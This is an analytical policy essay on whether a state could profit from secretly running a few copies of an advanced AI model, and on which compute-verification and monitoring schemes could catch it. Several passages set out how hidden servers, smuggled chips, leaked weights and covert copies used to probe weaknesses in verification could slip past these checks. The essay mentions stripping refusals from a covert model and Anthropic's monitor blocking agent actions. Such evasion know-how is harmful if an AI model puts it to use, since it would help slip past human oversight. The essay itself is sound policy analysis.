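All these programmes are famous because they succeeded or because the idea behind them proved important. Governments have presumably also received many proposals for revolutionary weapons that led nowhere, and few historians write about those. Like the AI companies' announcements, the record leaves out the total number of attempts, so we can't use it to estimate how often such ideas succeed.

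Popular accounts also give individuals too much credit. Wellerstein thinks this is partly because stories about scientists are more exciting than stories about large buildings. Secrecy also contributed. After the war, the American government could safely publish the physics of the bomb, so its official account focused on physics and omitted the engineering. Smith traces the image of Bletchley Park as a university common room mainly to memoirs from the 1970s and 1980s. Westwick warns more generally that a breakthrough obscures the decades of gradual progress that preceded it.

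Secrecy can also hide successes, as it can with AI discoveries. Three mathematicians with a new method are much easier to hide than an enormous factory, because outsiders have almost nothing to notice. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal cryptographic secrets only when they have nothing more to gain by keeping them. His own idea stayed secret for 27 years, even though GCHQ had hardly used it.

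## What large numbers of copies deliver: the case for mass deployment

The atomic bomb, stealth aircraft and Bletchley Park all needed thousands of people to carry out the ideas of a few. AI copies could do much of that work, at least the desk work, if a state could run enough of them. Several analysts expect this labour to matter more than any single brilliant idea. If they are right, a state that can hide only two servers has little to gain by cheating.

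### AI as a workforce

RAND researcher Lennart Heim argues in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country's total computing power matters more than the quality of its best model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and thought people would read too much into it. He compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and says a country with ten times as many chips can put ten times as many of them to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. The country can then reinvest the gains, so its lead grows. Heim put America's computing power at roughly ten times China's, though a chart in the same article implies about six times.

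Heim was writing about rival economies, but his reasoning clearly implies that the virtual employees of a cheat with 16 chips would be a negligible addition to the world's AI workforce. The main exception also comes from Heim, who writes that a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, although it can't make many or serve a large market. He used this comparison to explain how China could train competitive models with fewer chips, but it applies equally well to a state that wants to break one cipher.

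Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, turn the idea of an AI workforce into a formula. They define a country's "gross domestic intelligence" as

$$\text{GDI} = \text{IPW} \times \min(P_A, P_C)$$

where IPW is intelligence per watt, the useful output from each unit of power. $P_A$ is the power the country can deliver to AI, and $P_C$ is the power its AI chips could draw at full load. The smaller of the two sets the limit. A state with two hidden servers can easily find 20 kilowatts, so its limit is chips. If its covert model had ten times the intelligence per watt of American models, its total would rise from about one three-hundred-thousandth of America's to one thirty-thousandth.

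The formula adds up intelligence as if it were electricity. Dunnmon and colleagues recommend using the AI chips in America's laptops and desktop computers, because models small enough to run on them correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn questions in one study. They estimate that this would raise America's GDI two to four times for such questions, and it might be a good way to answer more everyday questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Erdős problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra solved in all six attempts, and a million laptops running far weaker models probably wouldn't solve it either. A total is a good measure of how many routine tasks a country can do, but the ability of the best single copy may matter more on one very hard task.

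Amodei's "country of geniuses" avoids this objection, since each of its 50 million inhabitants is brilliant. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports his warning that it may be the most serious national security threat in a century, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him imagining its arrival around 2027. Because the scenario combines very high ability with very large numbers, it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from each. A state that stole the model and ran 100 copies would have something closer to a university department of geniuses. It would lack the tools that require mass deployment but could still get much of the strategic advice.

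### Getting a technology into use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks inventing a technology first matters much less than getting people to use it. "Technologies only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users," he says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. Electricity and other general-purpose technologies have potential users in nearly every industry, so the countries that adopt them widely gain the most.

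Ding applies the argument to armies in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He was responding to a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic claimed that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". He replies that electricity took decades to change armies, and that it affected communications, transport and logistics more than weapons. He also points out that having leading companies doesn't guarantee wide use. China has large cloud computing providers, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

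On this view, a few copies would add almost nothing to national power. Secrecy would be an obstacle even for a state with a million hidden chips, because it couldn't use a covert model throughout its railways, hospitals and army without a great many people learning that the model existed.

Ding's evidence comes from technologies that are valuable because many people can use them. But a method for breaking one cipher may be valuable even if only one intelligence agency uses it. AI as a whole could therefore spread as slowly as electricity did, while a single result found with AI took effect within days.

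Unlike electricity, AI might also speed up its own adoption. Ding accepts that AI may differ from earlier technologies, especially if it begins to improve itself, but he doubts that organisations will adjust quickly. He cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". The engineers' main job became designing the conditions in which the AI worked, and an army would have far more to reorganise than a team of three.

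### How much growth comes from research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes an economic case for deploying AI in large numbers. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research. Investment in equipment and other capital explains about half of the growth. The economy also spends roughly 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so there is much more work for AI to take over outside research.

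Epoch AI adds that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could probably do most other jobs too. It examined 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, only one could be done by reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing samples and directing studies.

A state with a few copies would therefore probably see no noticeable economic growth from them. But growth is a poor measure of whether cheating is worthwhile, because reading a rival's war plans can be valuable without adding anything to national income. The figure of one-fifth is an average over all kinds of research, so it is also a poor guide to the value of one exceptional result.

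Growth matters more in a long rivalry, because a larger economy can pay for a larger army. If an economy grows five percentage points faster than its rival for ten years, the ratio of its size to its rival's rises by about 60%. But a state that runs a covert model on two hidden servers can also use declared models throughout its economy, so it doesn't have to give up that growth.

### Why research on AI needs chips twice over

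The case for running many copies is strongest when they are used to improve AI itself. In *Ban the H20*, Somala explains that automated AI research needs inference compute to run the AI researchers and training compute to carry out the experiments they propose. A state with more inference compute can explore more ideas at once, but it also needs enough training compute to test them.

The tests are expensive because researchers have to train one model with the new training method and another without it, then compare the two. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they may have to repeat the comparison at several sizes. Heim told ChinaTalk that advances in efficiency often come from large-scale experiments. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* lists research experiments among the things AI companies need computing for, and cites a report that OpenAI spends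 nearly ten times as much on computing as on salaries.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which means that neither replaces the other easily. Suppose AI research has the same elasticity and gives equal weight to thinking, $L$, and experiments, $C$. Its output is then

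$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{0.7-1}{0.7} \approx -0.43$$

If a laboratory starts with $L = C = 1$, ten times as much thinking multiplies its output by 2.4, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 3.7, and even unlimited thinking would multiply it by only about five. A covert laboratory with a thousandth of the first laboratory's experimental hardware could therefore never exceed about half a percent of the first's original output, however many good ideas its model produced.

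The elasticity of 0.7 comes from manufacturing, and Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research. If the true value were 1 or more, extra thinking would have no such ceiling. Some ideas for better algorithms also need only small experiments. But a state with 16 chips would have to divide them between running its model and testing the model's ideas, so it would probably fall behind in any long race to improve AI.

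AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes such a race in a fictional scenario. China steals American algorithms and finished models, but a shortage of computing power keeps it three to six months behind through 2028. The scenario shows what its writers expect and isn't evidence that they are right. It is also about catching up in AI, which a state doesn't need to do to use a stolen model against a cipher.

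### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Raj reports in Anthropic's *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, doing both research and engineering. An agent is a copy that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

The table below estimates the hardware for several such workforces, assuming two H200 servers per 100 copies, as in the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4. Commercial installations are probably more efficient, but the companies' own models may need much more computing per copy.

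| Workforce | Copies | H200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden servers | 100 | 16 | 20 kW |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search | 10,000 | 1,600 | 2 MW |
| Anthropic's main research platform | 30,000 | 4,800 | 6 MW |
| Mitre's million programmers | 1 million | 160,000 | 200 MW |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | 50 million | 8 million | 10 GW |

On these assumptions, Amodei's country would need more chips than the United States now uses for AI. Anthropic's agents would need thousands of chips for as long as they ran, about the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their checks to detect. Neither figure includes chips for experiments.

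Anthropic rates Claude's involvement in its AI research from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached that level, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at or above level 3, at which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5. Anthropic made these ratings itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

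A rating of who does the work doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

In November, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a somewhat different estimate after analysing internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewing the company's staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. This doesn't contradict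 the August figure, because METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when its staff already used AI, rather than with a company that had no AI.

METR warned that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said METR had concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

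Tens of thousands of agents, with ample chips for experiments, may have helped Anthropic make about two years' progress in one, which is a large advantage in a race to build better AI. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Anthropic would lose if it kept only its 100 most useful agents, though that comparison would matter most here. If most of the 30,000 agents do routine engineering, the company would slow down without them but might still have many of its best ideas.

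Large numbers of copies also create more work for supervisors. Anthropic passes every agent action on the platform through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 during August, or roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions analysed. A hundred copies that behaved the same way would produce about 70 blocked decisions a month, few enough for a small team to investigate each one.

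### More code, fewer finished products

Software development can benefit from large numbers of copies because they can produce code very quickly. About 50 automated workflows ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. Porting a program means adapting it to a different language or system. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so each workflow handled nearly 1,000 lines a day. The job suited AI well because the workflows could divide it among themselves and engineers could compare the new version's behaviour with the original's.

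Fifty workflows is not a large number on the scale of the table. Two servers could run them all at once if each workflow used a single copy of a model like Mistral Large 4. If each workflow used ten copies, the port would need ten servers, or would take five times as long on two. A state could therefore complete some very large programming jobs without mass deployment.

Other evidence suggests that writing more code doesn't produce a proportional increase in useful software. One firm told its engineers to double their output, a "2x" mandate, and the number of pull requests doubled. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, and engineers can raise the count by splitting one change into two, so we can't infer from the doubling how much more the firm's customers received.

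Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Amdahl's law would produce these figures if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%, unless the other work also sped up. The 36% estimate uses the largest increase in coding, so the true share may be higher.

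Part of the other work is checking, and human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The company still thinks that if efficiency keeps improving, 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would require AI to take over much of the reviewing and deciding as well as the coding. Until it does, a state that runs thousands of extra copies may mostly add to the backlog of work for people to check.

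### Which goals need numbers

Large-scale production takes many copies of a model because every additional unit of output requires additional work. An army that uses AI to schedule repairs, route supplies and guide drones must keep running it for every base and vehicle. A few covert copies could contribute an idea that improves the whole system, but declared models would still have to do the daily work.

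The number of copies needed for surveillance depends on how many people the state wants to watch. Suppose a government wants a 100-token note, about 75 words, on each of 100 million citizens every day. At the earlier rate of 2,000 tokens a second, two servers could write notes on about 1.7 million people a day. Covering everyone would take 58 times as much hardware, running some 5,800 copies, plus computing power to read the citizens' messages. The same two servers could instead write 100,000 tokens a day about each of 1,700 senior officials in a rival government, though the state would still have to intercept the officials' messages.

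Sustained research also favours numbers, despite the crowding that the ideas production function allows for, and it usually needs laboratories or experimental chips too.

Large numbers of copies also help with computer defence, because defenders have to search a great deal of software and install the repairs, while an attacker may need only one flaw. Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, worked with Claude Mythos, many of its systems proved relatively hard to attack. As with ciphers, declared models could find many of the flaws first.

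Breaking one cipher, proving one theorem or advising one leader doesn't require a separate copy for each customer, vehicle or citizen. The arguments of Heim, Ding and Epoch AI suggest that such results are only a small part of what makes a country powerful, but they give little reason to think that the results are impossible with 16 chips.

A cheating state could also combine the two approaches, using a few covert copies to look for an exceptional result and its declared models for work that needs many copies. If its declared hardware already matched its rivals', their advantage in total computing power would matter less than Heim's argument implies. A small state with few declared chips would lack that support and would benefit mainly from results it could use without a large workforce.

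## What verification proposals could detect or prevent at this scale

Designers of AI verification mostly want to stop the secret training of more powerful models and the secret running of very large numbers of copies. Both take thousands of chips, but a state looking for one exceptional result may need only two H200 servers. None of the main proposals includes a promise to find so little hardware, so the parties to an agreement would also need other safeguards, such as protecting models from theft.

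### The smallest installation inspectors would look for

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets an unusually low threshold, banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility, though they give the number only as an example. Two H200 servers come to exactly 16, so owning them would be allowed, even though running a covert model on them would breach the agreement. An inspector who found them in an ordinary office would need to learn what they were running to have grounds for complaint.

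The limit makes more sense as a safeguard against training. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$. Mistral Large 4 took two months to train on 4,000 newer chips. If each of those counts as 2.5 H100e, the same training would take 16 H100s about a century. The limit therefore works well against a state that has to train its own model, but it doesn't constrain a state that already has one.

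Baker and colleagues target much larger uses, those that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search would probably fall outside that scope, since it lasted less than four days and may have needed only about 1,600 H200s. They excluded smaller uses to avoid intruding on them, and they warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

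Lowering the threshold would make many more sites subject to inspection. Suppose the world has 200 million H100e and 1% of it sits in clusters of 16. That makes 125,000 sites, most of them presumably in universities and ordinary businesses. If inspectors visited 1,000 at random each year, any particular site would have less than a 1% chance of being visited that year. Inspectors would also have to examine what each machine was running, which is the intrusion that Baker and colleagues wanted to avoid.

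### Six layers of verification against two servers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" for checking compliance. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. At the scale they consider, any one layer could verify compliance if it worked fully.

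Inspectors can attach interception devices and sensors only to hardware they know about, so these tools reveal nothing about a hidden server. Features built into chips are more promising because they go wherever the chip goes. If every new chip stopped working without a regular signal from both governments, a hidden server made of such chips would stop too. But older chips would lack the feature, and Baker and colleagues list several unsolved engineering problems, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

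The verification layers that depend on people can work before anyone finds the hardware. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If each person who knew about a covert model had a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 such people would almost certainly be exposed within a year. A project with ten would have about a 10% chance of exposure in the first year and a 63% chance over ten years.

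Those odds might deter a cautious government, but exposure could come too late. Two servers could probably have produced the attack on HAWK within two months. Sanctions or a raid could stop further work, but the state would keep any results it had already recorded.

Monitoring AI experts would help less with controlling the use of a finished model than with controlling research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for agencies to interview and monitor. Many more people can run a finished model, such as the lawyer with twelve old V100 GPUs.

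Intelligence agencies are the remaining option. IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing, without relying on another country's cooperation. An agency might learn of a covert model from an intercepted conversation or a recruited official, but it is unlikely to notice the electricity use of two servers.

### How much hardware Plan A expects to miss

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate of how much compute would remain hidden. In its "Plan A", the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability together, pause near the level of the most gifted humans in the mid-2030s and put off superintelligence until 2040.

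Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the project expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. A state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, and the plan is meant to finish before then.

The 1.5% could refer to the world's chips or to China's, and the blog uses it for both. The difference is large, because China would have about 8% of the world's AI computing power before the deal, according to figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If all the missing chips were Chinese, 1.5% of the world's total would be nearly a fifth of China's.

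The AI Futures Project's own range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. One of the plan's authors describes a version of the scenario in which a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The table compares these figures, using 200 million H100e as the world total throughout.

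| Estimate | Hidden H100e | Share of world total | Share of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the project's range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 240,000 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
| High end of the project's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 18% |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 19% |

The blog's figure, read as a share of the world's chips, is therefore close to the project's worst case. The covert project in the scenario is much smaller, but still enormous compared with one that runs only a few copies. At 100 copies for every 16 H100e, it could run about three million copies of a model like Mistral Large 4. A cheat with that much hardware could break ciphers, advise its leaders and staff a large secret research programme at the same time.

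The estimate of more than a decade covers only the danger of a long race to build better AI. It rests on the argument that AI research depends heavily on computing power, of which the open laboratories would have far more. This is plausible for such a race, but it gives no reassurance about a single discovery. To be sure of finding 16 H100e among 200 million, a regime would have to account for at least 99.99999% of the total, which no one claims to be able to do.

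### What chip smuggling has already shown

Some countries have already failed to keep track of AI chips under US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025. Indictments and journalists' investigations account for fewer than 300,000 of these, and the rest is an inference about unreported cases. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diverted computing power comes to light, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

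The estimate seems reasonably robust, since Epoch AI got similar totals in two ways, about 530,000 H100e by counting chips that left legitimate supply chains and about 700,000 by estimating sales by dealers inside China. A ChinaTalk analyst's earlier estimate of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

Some known smuggling cases are at few-copy scale. A college student handled six A100s, an older Nvidia chip, equivalent to about 1.9 H100e in total. A merchant in Shenzhen handled 60, equivalent to about 19. Epoch AI notes that dealers are relatively visible because they have to find customers, while journalists learn much less about buyers who arrange their own imports. A government is more likely to arrange its own. At the median estimate, the smuggled chips would be enough for about 41,000 installations of 16 H100e each.

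Legal gaps can also make chips hard to track. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a loophole that let Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad buy controlled chips, and says it is unclear how many they bought. Under new guidance from the US Commerce Department, firms that bought such chips without a licence may keep using them until further notice. Verifying any later agreement would require finding these chips too.

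A global agreement should do better than export controls, because China would help look for the chips instead of tolerating their sale. Some of the necessary regulation also exists already. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that in January 2026 the US government began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and certify the security of the sites receiving the chips. It compares Plan A's chip rules to those for addictive medicines, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. The comparison is apt, but the medicine rules have never stopped small quantities of pills from reaching illegal buyers.

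### Preventing a better model from existing

The most direct safeguard is to prevent anyone from making a better model. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would limit training and research, and inspectors would check that permitted training uses only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

This safeguard can't undo training that has already happened. If an agreement allowed only models weaker than GPT-6 Astra, for example, every stored copy of Astra's weights would become a potential covert model. The parties could promise to delete their copies, but inspectors have no way to count them. The longer governments wait to agree, the more capable the models that someone might secretly keep.

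Better algorithms could also undermine the limits on training. A reader discussing AI 2040 argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and called for restrictions on publication. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. A third argued that even without publication, both governments would learn of such an algorithm if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, and either could then use it secretly.

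Cheaper chips would weaken the limits more gradually. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of computing falls 30% a year. At that rate, hardware equal to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $14,000 ten years later. An agreement could slow the price decline by restricting chipmaking, but this would hurt everyone who uses computers.

Ordinary computers also make verification difficult. Plan A would exempt today's phones and laptops because training one frontier model on them would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world, which even the Chinese government couldn't do in secret, according to Astral Codex Ten. But that calculation is about training, and a single desktop can run some large models, although slowly.

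### Protecting the weights

If better models exist, their owners can try to keep anyone from copying them. Under Plan A, companies would keep models in guarded data centres. Staff would search people entering and leaving for storage devices, and the outgoing connection would be so slow that sending the weights out would take decades.

A slow connection also limits how many people can use the model. For the 1,060 GB file of Mistral Large 4 to take ten years to copy, all outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 27 kilobits a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem from the 1990s. At four bytes per token, that allows about 840 tokens a second, less than half what two H200 servers might generate. This could perhaps be enough for a research laboratory, but not for a service with millions of users. Larger models would be easier to protect, because a file 100 times as large allows 100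 times as much traffic over the same ten years.

Searches and slow connections protect best against outside thieves and disloyal staff. When the state that wants the covert model also controls the data centre, its own guards are no protection. Foreign auditors would then have to stop every attempt to copy the model, because the state would need to succeed only once.

Some of a model's capabilities may leak even if its weights stay secure. IFP recommends that the US government help companies counter "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a new model on a better model's answers. Doing this still requires enough chips for training, so limits on training remain useful.

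A covert project could use an open-weight model without stealing it. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would not track down existing copies. Astral Codex Ten admits that the ban is a real loss of freedom. To compensate, companies would have to publish their research so that others with enough hardware could build comparable models. This would spread power more widely, but the people running a covert project could read the research too.

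### Giving all parties equally capable models

A covert model loses most of its value if rivals can find the same ideas with declared models that are just as good. Plan A would keep declared models equally capable by raising the limit for both countries at the same time and giving other countries access. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power.

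Scher and colleagues would instead freeze capability, which keeps dangerous models from being available to steal but lets any secret lead last much longer. Plan A shortens such a lead, but each increase in the capability limit results in a more capable model that someone might copy. The freeze is safer if governments can account for all existing models more capable than it allows, and riskier otherwise.

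Forethought, a research organisation otherwise sympathetic to Plan A, objects mainly to the stock of computing power the plan would create, which it calls "dry tinder". Forethought reads the plan as increasing the world's computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

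Plan A would make each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. American ones would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would need regular permission from the other government to keep running. Forethought doubts that either side could detect a violation quickly enough, since a delay of even a few days might let the cheat finish or copy its weights elsewhere. It doubts even more that a government would actually destroy the other's data centres. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because the other side would destroy its data centres in return.

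A few hidden copies could make detection harder by finding weaknesses in the verification system. Forethought worries that a cheat could use millions of copies for this, and proposes that AI models everywhere should refuse to help. A declared model might refuse, but a state could remove the restriction from a covert one. The results on encryption also suggest that finding a single weakness may take far fewer than millions of copies. Designers could use declared models to test the system first, as they can with ciphers.

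Forethought leans towards freezing the amount of hardware and letting models improve slowly through better software. This avoids a build-up of hardware that could fuel rapid progress later, but it would probably help a cheat with only a few servers, because hidden chips can use better software as soon as it leaks. If models instead improve mainly by growing larger, a few servers may no longer have enough memory to run them. Forethought acknowledges the risk of leaks and suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, or software designed to run well only on the declared kind of hardware. It is undecided about which approach is safer overall.

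Having equal models also means that the leading country must give up its lead. Forethought fears that Plan A would bring China almost level with the United States, so that China would be much better placed to win if the deal broke down. An American government that shared this fear might refuse to sign, or might secretly keep a better model.

### Making ciphers replaceable

Governments can limit the damage from a secret codebreaking method by preparing to change ciphers quickly. A state with such a method can read their messages until someone else discovers the flaw and users finish switching. If discovery takes one year and replacement takes five, that state has six years of access. Cutting the replacement time to six months reduces this to a year and a half.

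Users can also encrypt each message with two unrelated ciphers, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. If each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a covert model can find, and the flaws are independent, the chance that the model can break both is 0.25%. But if the two ciphers are based on similar mathematics, a single discovery might break both, as the recent work on structured lattices suggests.

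Neither measure requires inspectors or a treaty, and both protect against codebreakers who don't use AI as well. But changing ciphers doesn't protect messages a rival has already intercepted and stored. Replacing ciphers is also slow in equipment that is hard to update. The deadline for American agencies to adopt quantum-resistant key exchange, for example, is six years after NIST published the new standards.

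### Watching for the physical steps that follow an idea

Weapons are easier to monitor than the ideas behind them. A nuclear programme, for example, needs large, specialised plants, which inspectors can look for without knowing whether the idea for a weapon came from a person or a covert model. Scher and colleagues draw on the precedent of arms-control and nonproliferation agreements, noting that countries have intervened before to stop violations.

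Plan A would extend the approach to industry in general. The United States, China and other members would confine AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all of them could monitor. This might reveal a new kind of factory before it produced many weapons. But as AI did more of the world's work, the zones would contain more of the economy, and governments would have to let their rivals monitor it.

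Physical monitoring works best when an idea requires something new and conspicuous. It works less well against a state that already has aircraft factories or nuclear plants, because a better design might change only what they produce. Detecting the change may not be enough either, since the Soviet Union knew about the American stealth programme decades before Russia flew its own stealth combat aircraft.

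The physical steps in codebreaking may have happened decades earlier, when the state built its listening stations. A state that used a new method to read stored messages would look the same from outside as one that couldn't read them. Strategic advice leaves even less to observe, since a leader who follows it uses the same diplomats and soldiers as before.
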